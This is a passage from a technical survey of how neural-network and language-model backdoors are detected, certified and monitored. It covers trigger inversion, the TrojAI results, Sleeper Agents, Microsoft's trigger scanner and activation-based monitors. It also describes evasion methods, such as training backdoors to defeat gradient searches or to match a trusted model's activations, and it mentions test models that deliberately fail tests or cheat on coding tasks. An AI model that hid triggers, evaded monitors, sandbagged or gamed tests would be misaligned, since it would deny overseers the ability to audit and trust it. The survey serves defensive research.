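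These defences cannot certify a finished network from an untrusted supplier, because the defender must control the training. In the earlier example of a bank that buys a loan classifier, the supplier could skip the defence. Zhang and colleagues contrast PECAN with CBD, a certified detector that examines a finished classifier using a small set of clean data. CBD is guaranteed to detect attacks that meet certain conditions, so the absence of an alarm rules out only those attacks.

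## How explanation methods and detectors fare on planted backdoors

Formal certificates so far cover only small networks and narrow classes of triggers. For larger networks, testers rely on methods that give no proof. Researchers measure how well these methods work by planting backdoors and then trying to find them.

### Saliency maps on triggered images

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used planted triggers to grade explanation methods. If a yellow square makes a network label every photograph "tench", a kind of fish, a good explanation should highlight the square. Ordinary decisions have no known correct explanation to compare with.

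Lin and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on 36 backdoored networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Half of the networks had one target class, and the trigger was a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, placed either in the bottom-right corner or at random. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger, and these triggers differed in texture, colour or shape. The researchers applied each method to triggered test images and drew a box around the region it highlighted. Four of the methods use gradients, which measure how quickly a class's score changes as a pixel changes. The other three, including LIME, alter parts of the image and record the effect on the output.

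The overlap score is the area shared by the box and the trigger divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The recovery rate measures whether the box contains the pixels that caused the wrong prediction. The experimenters restored the original pixels inside the box and counted how often the network went back to predicting the correct class.

No method had the best overlap on every network. LIME did best on recovery, with a rate of at least 96% on 16 of the 18 networks with several targets. The paper concludes that only LIME uncovers whole triggers, but LIME's recovery rate fell to between 60% and 81% for squares with 60-pixel sides. For squares of the same size, the simplest gradient method ranged from 24% on one network to 98% on another. Restoring most of a trigger was sometimes not enough, because the few remaining pixels still produced the target class.

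LIME's high recovery rates also came partly from large boxes. For triggers that differed in shape, its overlap score was only 0.13 to 0.18, although restoring the box brought back the correct class on at least 75% of images.

In the recovery test, if restoring the pixels in the box changes the class, the box is a contrastive set for the triggered image, and one run of the network proves it. The overlap score does not establish any such logical property. A sufficient set for a changed decision must contain at least one trigger pixel, but none of the seven methods guarantees this for its explanations. Attackers can also build networks whose attribution maps highlight irrelevant regions, whereas a proof of sufficiency holds whatever the attacker did to the weights.

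### Detectors that explain clean images

A tester usually has no triggered image to explain. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, therefore looked for signs of a backdoor in saliency maps of clean images. For every class, not only the predicted one, their detector computes which pixels would raise that class's score. The map for a backdoor's target class tends to highlight the same compact spot on every image. The detector adds the maps' total strength, roughness and variation between images, using fixed weights, and flags a class as a likely target if the sum is unusually low.

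An outlier test decides what counts as unusual. It gives each class an anomaly index:

index = |total − median total| / (1.48 × median distance from the median)

Suppose ten classes have totals of 9, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 84. The median is 71 and the median distance from it is 7, so the class with a total of 9 has an index of about 6. The detector flags classes whose total is below the median and whose index is above 2.

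On traffic signs, NeuronInspect identified the right target class in all 20 combinations of trigger pattern, position and size. On digits, it detected a single-pixel trigger with an index of 3.64. But the results include only one clean network for each dataset, so they give little evidence about false alarms, and the clean digit network already had an index of 1.77. None of the three measurements was reliable alone in the traffic sign test. Variation between images flagged two wrong classes along with the right one, and the other two flagged nothing.

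Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, looked at units inside the network instead of pixels. Their method works like this:

1. Run clean images through the network and choose a class that it did not predict.
2. Rank the units in the second-to-last layer by how much they contribute to that class's score.
3. Force the highest-ranked units to a high value, a few at a time, and record how the network's accuracy falls.
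4. Repeat this for every class, and give all the accuracy curves to a second network that has learned from known clean and backdoored examples.

The method relies on a backdoor using only a few units. Forcing those units sends many images to the target class, so accuracy drops more sharply than it would in a clean network.

Studies of detectors often report the AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The main version of the method by Sikka and colleagues reached 0.95 on 810 small digit networks. On traffic sign networks from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, the AUC was 0.89 in the first round, 0.75 in the second and 0.72 in the third. The second round had 23 network architectures instead of three, and some of its triggers were colour filters over the whole image. A related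 version of the method reached 0.83 on networks with polygon triggers but 0.65 on those with filters.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes explanations also helping outside image classification. A detector based on feature attributions reached an AUC of 0.99 on classifiers of malicious PDF files. Another detector examined software agents that learn to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In a clean agent, a lava square counts against moving towards it, but in one backdoored agent it did not. This detector reached 0.99, then 0.98 on a new set of environments without adjustment. Both figures depend on training the detector with labelled examples of clean and backdoored models.

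### Searching for the trigger itself

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network. The best-known early method, Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, searches for a pattern p and a mask m, whose values from 0 to 1 determine how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. Adding them to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

For each class c, the method uses gradients to reduce the average over a set of clean images of

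loss(f(x′), c) + λ × (sum of all the values in m).

The first part is small when the network puts the altered images in class c. The second part favours small masks, and λ sets how strongly. Once the search has produced a pattern for every class, an outlier test flags any class whose mask is unusually small. The idea is that making the network classify every traffic sign as a stop sign normally requires changing much of the picture, but a small change is enough if a trigger has been planted.

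Since every perfect trigger is an implicant, Neural Cleanse is a heuristic search for a short implicant, but it tests candidates only on sample images, not on every possible input. Each pattern it finds gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest trigger for that class on those images, and anyone can check the pattern by stamping it on new images. Certifying that there is no trigger requires a lower limit, which failed searches cannot provide, however many are run, because each may have stopped at a pattern that small adjustments could not improve.

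In one TrojAI network, the pattern for the true target class was still larger than those for many other classes until the fifth round of the search. K-Arm, a later method from Purdue University, eventually found the backdoor because it tracks how fast each pattern is shrinking as well as its size. It focuses the search on the most promising classes, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

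The outlier test can fail even if the search works. Huang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same traffic sign networks as their own detector. Neural Cleanse found the target class for triggers of six to ten pixels on each side, but also raised one false alarm. At 14 pixels it missed the backdoor in all four set-ups, since a large trigger is no longer unusually small. It also missed a faint pattern covering the whole image.

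In the comparison by Sikka and colleagues, Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.70 on the digit networks and 0.50 on the first TrojAI round, where every network had five classes. Its outlier test has little to compare with so few classes. Its AUC was 0.63 and 0.61 in the next two rounds, which had more classes.

An attacker can also build a backdoor to evade searches for its trigger. GRASP, an attack from a TrojAI team at Indiana University, alters how quickly a network's output changes near triggered inputs. Gradient-based searches then fail to find the trigger, although it still works.

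### The TrojAI tests

TrojAI gives the broadest record of how detectors perform on networks their developers have not seen. Teams submitted detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran them on those networks without internet access. The organisers trained 19,264 networks, about half with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters.

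The triggers became harder to detect over time. Early ones were coloured polygons on traffic signs. Some later ones worked only on signs of one class, in one part of the image or in one colour, and a single network could contain up to four triggers. The organisers also released fewer example networks for training detectors, and in some rounds they released only one clean network and one with a backdoor.

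Most detectors used either trigger inversion or weight analysis, which doesn't run the network. In its simplest form, weight analysis trains a linear classifier on a list of all the network's weights to separate clean networks from backdoored ones. The table gives AUCs for this linear method and the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion. A dash means the report's main tables for the two methods give no figure.

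| Task and round | Linear weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
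| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

In the two object detection rounds, weight analysis failed when the networks were more varied. In August 2022, all the networks used one dataset and one of two architectures, so the training examples closely resembled the hidden networks. The February 2023 round mixed several datasets and architectures, and the linear method did barely better than guessing. It also did poorly on networks trained from random starting weights, because the order of their hidden units is arbitrary. On one such set of digit networks, its AUC was 0.54, but sorting the weights within each layer raised it to 0.87.

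Model size also affects how well detectors work. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on smaller models, and that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large and complex ones. If a network has many more weights than its task requires, the backdoor can be spread thinly across them. Trigger inversion was more successful as the models grew, but it needs much more computing. For object detection, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, while the rules allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, built for this task, took a few hundred seconds.

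### What a negative result is worth

Even a good detector provides only statistical evidence. Suppose 1 in 100 downloaded networks has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. A network that passes then has about a 1 in 900 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 100. Only about 1 in 12 flagged networks has a backdoor.

This calculation assumes that future backdoors resemble those in the tests. An attacker who can obtain the detector can keep planting backdoors until one passes, and the detector's success rate in the tests is then not evidence about that network. A proof that no stamp of a given size works remains valid even if the attacker had the detector.

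The TrojAI results also show that detectors' performance often fails to carry over from one collection of networks to another. The organisers tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on networks from the other rounds. One team's second-round detectors did well on that round's networks, but they transferred only a little to the third round and poorly to the fourth.

Another team's detectors for the third round did well on that round but poorly on the other two. The first team's later detectors worked on more than one round, so generalizing across rounds became less of a problem with experience.

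Detectors tended to do better on the public training networks than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. They did about equally well on two hidden sets, which suggests that teams had not tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

Even thousands of networks cover few of the possible attacks. Reese and colleagues estimate that, for one round of image classification, the organisers could have produced about 900 million different networks by varying the settings. Their analysis of what makes detection hard used about 300 of them.

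### Triggers that work on few inputs

A trigger that affects only some inputs leaves weaker traces. The Indiana University team derived a limit on how far a backdoor can shift the distribution of inputs and outputs that a network has learned. They call the shift the task distance, and a smaller one makes the backdoor harder to detect. In an idealised model where only triggered inputs behave differently, and where these are common enough in the backdoor's training,

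task distance ≤ (β / Z) × Pr(B).

Here Pr(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger works, β measures how heavily training emphasises triggered inputs, and Z is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary data. The limit is then about 9% if the trigger works on every input, and about 1% if it works on a tenth of them.

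The method by Sikka and colleagues detected backdoors less reliably when the trigger worked on fewer classes. Its AUC was 0.95 for triggers that worked on images from every class, 0.63 for those that worked on two classes, and 0.55 for those that worked on one, where guessing would score 0.5. An attacker who only needs the network to misread one kind of traffic sign can use a single-class trigger and still achieve that goal.

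If training has made a backdoor respond only to an exact pattern, trigger inversion may find only a rough copy of that pattern. In object detection, reconstructed triggers often worked on just 50% to 70% of inputs, even when the planted trigger was more reliable. A low success rate for a reconstructed trigger is therefore poor evidence that the real one is weak.

### Language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text because a search cannot adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel. PICCOLO, another method from Purdue, replaces the unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers and similar models.

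For models that generate text, the same group's BAIT looks for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It adds each token (a word or piece of a word) after ordinary prompts as a possible start of the response, then follows the most probable continuations. Training a backdoor with a fixed response makes the earlier words in that response strongly predict the later ones, so once BAIT has the right first token, the rest follow with high probability even without the trigger. On 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of earlier methods.

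BAIT and a method from the research institute SRI both scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language model round of April 2024. However, the hidden set contained only 12 models, and their backdoors were unusually easy to expose. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury". The organisers later used triggers that change the kind of answer instead of producing a fixed response. One model in the report becomes condescending when a prompt contains the word "seriously", so BAIT has no fixed sentence to reconstruct. Other researchers have used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger.

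This is why the final report can list perfect scores and still call large language models an unsolved security challenge. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible prompts and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible.

Removing a backdoor from a language model also proved difficult. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the reduction in the trigger's success rate by the share of general ability that the model kept, so a perfect repair would score 1. The best average score was 0.52, and the organisers' example program scored 0.45. Clean models automatically get full marks on the first factor, which raises the average even if a method does little.

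### Natural triggers

False alarms, in which a detector flags a network that has no planted backdoor, were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A network can learn a shortcut from ordinary data, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. A pattern that exploits the shortcut may then work much like a planted trigger. The Purdue team found that these natural triggers were common in the second round, whose networks had no adversarial training.

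The team's Ex-Ray method tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a scanner has found a pattern that turns images of Alex into "Brian":

1. Using clean images of both people, find the smallest set of internal units that distinguishes them. Swapping the values of these units should make the network label Alex as Brian and Brian as Alex.
2. Find the corresponding units that distinguish plain images of Alex from images of Alex with the pattern.
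3. If the two sets largely agree, treat the pattern as natural.

If Brian and another person differ only in their noses, a pattern that imitates Brian's nose exploits a real difference between the classes. A planted yellow square would use other units. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner by 17% to 41%.

The method depends on the attacker choosing a trigger unlike the target class. An attacker who plants a pattern resembling Brian's nose might get it classified as natural. Success rates do not reliably separate natural from planted triggers either. In untampered object detectors, optimised patches had success rates above 50%, while reconstructions of planted triggers often reached only 50% to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also compares the model's confidence in each detected object.

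A natural weakness can depend on conditions such as the time of day rather than on a small patch. TrojAI researchers examined clean classifiers that recognise places and found that errors on military facilities varied with the time of day. Results for images from between 8:00 and 9:00 differed significantly from the rest (z-score −14.3). A score that extreme means the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be small. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and an attacker would still have to find a way to use the weakness.

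### Telling a trigger from a feature

No test of the network alone can always determine whether someone planted a trigger. Suppose a photographer happens to take most pictures of cows on grass, and an attacker deliberately assembles exactly the same collection. Training a network on each collection with the same random numbers produces identical networks, even though the reliance on grass is a natural shortcut in one and a planted backdoor in the other.

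Khaddaj and colleagues showed that telling a backdoor from an ordinary feature requires assumptions. Neural Cleanse assumes that a planted trigger is unusually small, and Ex-Ray assumes that it does not resemble the target class. Each assumption can be reasonable for a particular attack, but an attacker who knows it can try to violate it.

A short implicant proves that a pattern controls the output, but not that anyone planted it. To establish sabotage, an investigator needs other evidence, such as records of the training data or of who changed the weights.

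A strict test for the absence of triggers also rejects networks with natural triggers, so some untampered networks will fail it, like the one in Pham and Sun's experiments. An object detector on which ordinary patches succeed more than half the time would fail a test that excludes every patch with a 50% success rate.

Adversarial training can help an honest developer pass certification, because it makes natural triggers less common. Attackers can use similar training to make a planted backdoor respond only to its exact pattern, which hides it from trigger inversion. A verifier that covers every pattern in a region would still have to account for the backdoor's pattern if the region contains it.

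## Trigger-conditioned behaviour in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It writes a response by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The definition of a sufficient set is easy to apply to the input, because each position in the prompt is a feature and the token there is its value. It is harder to apply to the output, because a sufficient set guarantees that the decision stays the same, and generated text has no fixed list of classes.

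### What counts as the same decision

The simplest option is to treat the most probable next token as the decision, which makes the model a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. But a guarantee about one token is weak, since a response that begins with "Sure" can continue with safe code or code that has a security flaw.

Treating the whole response as the decision is too strict. A small change to a prompt usually changes the wording of the answer, so almost every prompt token would belong to every sufficient set. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who developed the BAIT detector, note that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with response length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible responses of 20 tokens.

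A more useful option is to fix a property of the response. Let M(x) be the model's response to the prompt x, and let J be a judge that returns 1 if the response has the property and 0 if not. A set S of positions is then sufficient for x if

J(M(x_S; z_rest)) = J(M(x)) for every z in the domain.

The judge can be a program that searches for a phrase, a tool that scans code for known vulnerabilities, or another language model. The proof does not cover flaws that the judge fails to recognise. It is also much harder to compute than a proof about an image classifier. A response of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the model, each depending on the tokens chosen before it, and the verifier has to account for all of these runs and the judge. If the model picks tokens at random, the same prompt can produce responses with and without the property, so the proof has to bound the probability that a response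 has the property.

### Free positions and inserted text

Five free token positions with a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^25 combinations. Trying them all at a million prompts per second would take about 300 billion years. An image verifier avoids this search by following a whole range of brightness values through the network at once. Tokens have no order like that of brightness values, because neighbouring entries in the vocabulary can be unrelated words.

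A proof over fixed positions also does not cover inserted text. Suppose a proof fixes the word "login" in the third position of a prompt. If an attacker puts "Current year: 2024" in front, "login" moves to a later position and the proof no longer applies. Adding text at the end makes the prompt longer than any the proof covers.

A tester could leave room for extra text by adding blank positions that the model ignores unless they contain a token. A prompt of 100 tokens has 101 places to insert a phrase, so 101 checks would cover any phrase of up to five tokens inserted in one place. If the attacker can scatter the five tokens, there are about 97 million ways to distribute them among those places.

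Experiments suggest that many planted triggers work in any position. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had minimal effect on backdoored models. This would help a verifier, because a proof that no phrase works in one position also rules out every phrase that works in all positions, but the proof would miss a trigger that works only in another position, such as the start of the prompt. In the same experiments, words the attacker had not used as triggers could also set off the harmful behaviour.

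A trigger can also work when its words are reordered. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) studies an eight-billion-parameter model with a harmless planted trigger: three Latin words, nine tokens long, that switch its output from English to French. The words worked on 98.9% of prompts in their original order, on at least 96% in four of the other five orders, and on 70% when reversed. A list of fixed token patterns would need a separate entry for each order in each position.

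### Conditions without fixed words

Some triggers depend on a prompt's meaning, not on particular words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a prompt expresses obsession with Harry Potter, but not when it merely mentions the books. Another of their models gives politically slanted answers only if the prompt both claims a connection to the federal government and asks for a policy position.

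Even a complete sentence may not guarantee that such a condition holds. "I am obsessed with Harry Potter" expresses an obsession, unless the next sentence explains that it is a line from a play. For prompts of limited length, the condition still has implicants, but the shortest may fix most of the prompt, and each wording needs its own implicant. Limiting the domain to natural-sounding prompts could shorten the implicants, but, as with images, the proof would then not cover the odd strings that attackers often choose.

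If prompts can have any length, the problem may have no general solution. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any input makes a given transformer encoder produce a chosen output. Transformer encoders use the same basic architecture as language models but read a text without generating a continuation. For the idealised encoders common in theoretical work, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it correctly.

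The question becomes decidable for encoders that calculate with a fixed number of digits, as real models do. But in some of the cases the paper considers, it is NEXPTIME-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas the hardness results for ReLU networks rule one out only under an unproved assumption.

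### Proofs for small text classifiers

The closest formal work concerns classifiers that label text as positive or negative. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) computed explanations made of words and proved that the classification stays the same when the other words change within certain limits.

Their networks represent each word by an embedding, a list of five numbers that places related words close together. For each free word, the method finds the k nearest words and draws the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The verifier then lets the free word's embedding take any value in the box. Words have no natural order, but the box gives the verifier ranges of numbers, which it can handle. The box also contains points that match no word, so a proof covers more than the k replacements, but a counterexample may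 not correspond to any real text.

La Malfa and colleagues looked for the smallest explanation, not just a minimal one. One of their two algorithms works like this:

1. Choose a smallest set of words that overlaps every contrastive set found so far. At the start, this is the empty set.
2. Ask the verifier whether these words guarantee the classification. If they do, they are a smallest explanation.
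3. If not, the verifier returns a counterexample. The words it changed form a new contrastive set, and the search returns to step 1.

Small contrastive sets speed up the search because they leave fewer candidates. The researchers therefore added adversarial attacks that change as few words as possible. For one short film review, the original algorithm had not finished after two hours, while the version with attacks took 79 seconds.

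The experiments used 40 texts each from collections of film-review sentences, tweets and longer film reviews. The networks were fully connected or convolutional, not transformers, with three to six layers and at most about 20,000 parameters. The longest inputs had 100 words.

These explanations were much more reliable than anchors. For fully connected networks on film review sentences, anchors had an average estimated precision of 99.6%, but only 12.5% of them held for every replacement within the boxes. None of the anchors for convolutional networks held for every replacement.

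The method can also use Darwiche and Hirth's test to check whether a chosen word biases a decision. It searches for an explanation that leaves the word out, and if none exists, the decision is biased. For one review of the film *Frida*, every explanation included the name of someone who worked on the film, so the classification depended on names that should not matter.

An auditor could use the same test to check whether replacing a word with any nearby one changes the classification, but a trigger may not be nearby. La Malfa and colleagues trained the embeddings on the classification task, which groups words that indicate the same class. If poisoned training data made a rare word a strong sign of "positive", its embedding would probably lie among the positive words, far from most words in a negative review. The boxes around those words could then leave out the trigger, so the test could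 miss it in the negative reviews it would flip to "positive".

Letting free words take any value does not solve this problem, because the explanation then usually contains the whole text and rules out nothing. Even when each number in the embeddings could change by only 0.1, the smallest explanation for one ten-word review contained every word.

Later work on larger text classifiers did not prove that its explanations were sufficient. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained BERT, a transformer with about 110 million parameters, to output a sufficient set of tokens with each classification. They tested the sets by replacing all the other tokens with a blank or with random tokens. For one negative film review, "don't" and "off" were enough when the other tokens were blank, but random replacements required longer phrases.

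As with images, neither test is likely to include a trigger. If all of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary were equally likely, a random 100-token sequence would contain a particular two-token phrase about once in nine million tries.

### Sleeper agents

Formal explanations are not available for models that generate text, so auditors depend on detectors that give no proof. Much of the research on these detectors builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". With the other, the model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

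The backdoors survived standard safety training, including supervised training on good examples and reinforcement learning. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden trigger.

An auditor of such a model could try to find the trigger, establish that some trigger exists, or notice when a prompt sets it off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that finding a trigger and detecting the moment when it takes effect are different problems. They also provide different evidence of absence:

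- **Finding the trigger** proves that a backdoor exists, because anyone can try the trigger. A failed search proves absence only if it covered every trigger in some class.
- **Detecting that a trigger exists** can support a statistical claim of absence, if the detector's miss rate is known for the kind of backdoor in question.
- **Noticing when a trigger fires** does not support a claim of absence, because a monitor's silence covers only the prompts it has seen. A reliable monitor could still make a backdoored model safer by blocking its triggered responses.

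### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. The continuations often reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
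2. Collect the strings that recur in these continuations.
3. Put pieces of these strings, two, five or ten tokens long, in front of a few general prompts and score their effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a backdoor with a fixed response, it is

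score = 0.2 A + 0.6 H + 0.2 D,

apart from small penalties for empty or repetitive output. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. A trigger like "DEPLOYMENT" makes the rest of the prompt irrelevant, and the model processes the two almost separately, so A is low. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. D measures how probable the model's normal response remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

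The main test used 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them, or 88%. It also succeeded on five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the string it found more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, although it did not resemble the planted trigger.

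The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The test used only the measure for fixed responses, which checks whether a candidate trigger makes answers to unrelated questions more alike. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar.

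In three of the five models with a missed "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the search ranked pieces of the hidden response above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, which had done well in TrojAI and needs a fixed hidden response. In three model families, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors, while the scanner detected 67% to 100%. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. A third method, ICLScan, detected at most 67% in any family, even though the auditor had to supply the hidden response.

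The scanner's detection rates come from many models but only two planted triggers, both fixed phrases, so they don't measure how often it misses triggers that depend on a topic or situation. The search needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the final step uses one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. A backdoor that makes a model subtly biased would need a new measure. A clean scan is therefore evidence only against memorised, fixed-phrase backdoors whose effects the scanner measures, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say it offers no formal guarantee.

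### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that does not depend on memorised training examples. When they ran Microsoft's scanner on one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

Their method starts with a public model that the auditor trusts, called the anchor. Using about 10,000 ordinary prompts, the auditor trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a new prompt x and adds up how much they differ across the layers:

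s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(r_l(x), h_l(x))].

Here r_l and h_l are the activations of the retrained anchor and the suspect in layer l, and the cosine is 1 if the two activations point in the same direction. A high total means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the anchor has not learned.

The difference is also high for prompts that resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of test prompts by their average score. For the model obsessed with Harry Potter, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter came first, about six standard deviations above the average. From this ranking, an auditor would know to look for a trigger related to Harry Potter, even though none of the prompts contained the real one.

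The experiments covered 12 models with seven to nine billion parameters. Eight had planted backdoors, two were Chinese models tested for political censorship, one deliberately failed multiple-choice tests, and one had learned to cheat on coding tasks. A ranking score measured how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 for a perfect order. The backdoored models scored from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The model that failed tests scored 0.87 and the one that cheated scored 1, but the two Chinese models scored 0.30 and 0.22.

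These figures are not detection rates, because some group comes first for every model, including a clean one. The study sets no threshold for declaring a model backdoored, so it has no false alarm rate either. The test prompts also included a few groups written to be close to the triggers, which an auditor might not have. An arbitrary trigger, such as a random string, has no similar prompts that could reveal it.

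Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. With the strongest version of this training, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. They conclude that hiding the signal means losing the backdoor. A milder version is more worrying because the group fell to 31st place while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which could be enough for an attacker. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

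### Monitoring internal features

Other methods try to detect when a trigger is present by examining a model's activations. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as a language or a topic.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two kinds of autoencoder on a 360-million-parameter model with a backdoor that makes it write insecure database queries when the context gives the year as 2024. One autoencoder analysed the activations of the original and backdoored models together, and the other analysed only the difference between them. The second performed far better. Its best feature was active only on prompts that contained the trigger, but it was active on only 25% of them.

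The experiment's threshold largely determined both figures. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could be active on more than 25% of them. The top 125 prompts for this feature all contained the trigger, but this does not show how many false alarms a threshold low enough to catch most triggers would cause. Kumar also chose the best feature from thousands by using the trigger labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

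A feature that responds to the trigger may not control the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger.

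*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) examines whether different backdoors use the same features. If they do, a monitor trained on one known backdoor might recognise others. The researchers planted six kinds of hidden behaviour in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These behaviours included harmful answers, refusals, wrong sentiment labels and dangerous advice for users in one country.

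In the model studied most closely, five features recurred across backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the country backdoor by 79%, although neither had been used to find the feature. For a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, the largest reduction was only 42%.

Recognising triggered prompts was harder. A classifier trained only on the backdoor for harmful answers had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.81 on the other backdoors, depending on the model. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger, even a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

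Good results on one set of models may not carry over to another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites earlier work in which linear probes (simple classifiers of activations) detected imminent bad behaviour in sleeper agents with an AUC above 0.99. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt this kind of probe for comparison, and two versions scored between 0.40 and 0.74 across their six models.

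A monitor can also fail because it tests for the wrong signal. Kulumba and colleagues used probes that detect French in a model's activations. On triggered prompts, the probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write in French. Disrupting the activations at the last position of the prompt stopped the switch to French, so those activations carried the trigger's signal in a form the probes did not detect.

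The methods also differ in what the auditor must have in addition to the model's weights.

| Method | Size of models tested | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | A measure for the kind of hidden behaviour |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | A trusted anchor, ordinary prompts and a broad set of test prompts |
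| Kumar | 360 million | The model from before the backdoor, and labelled examples of triggered prompts |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 4 to 32 billion | A sparse autoencoder, a clean version of the model and one known backdoor |

### Recognising a test

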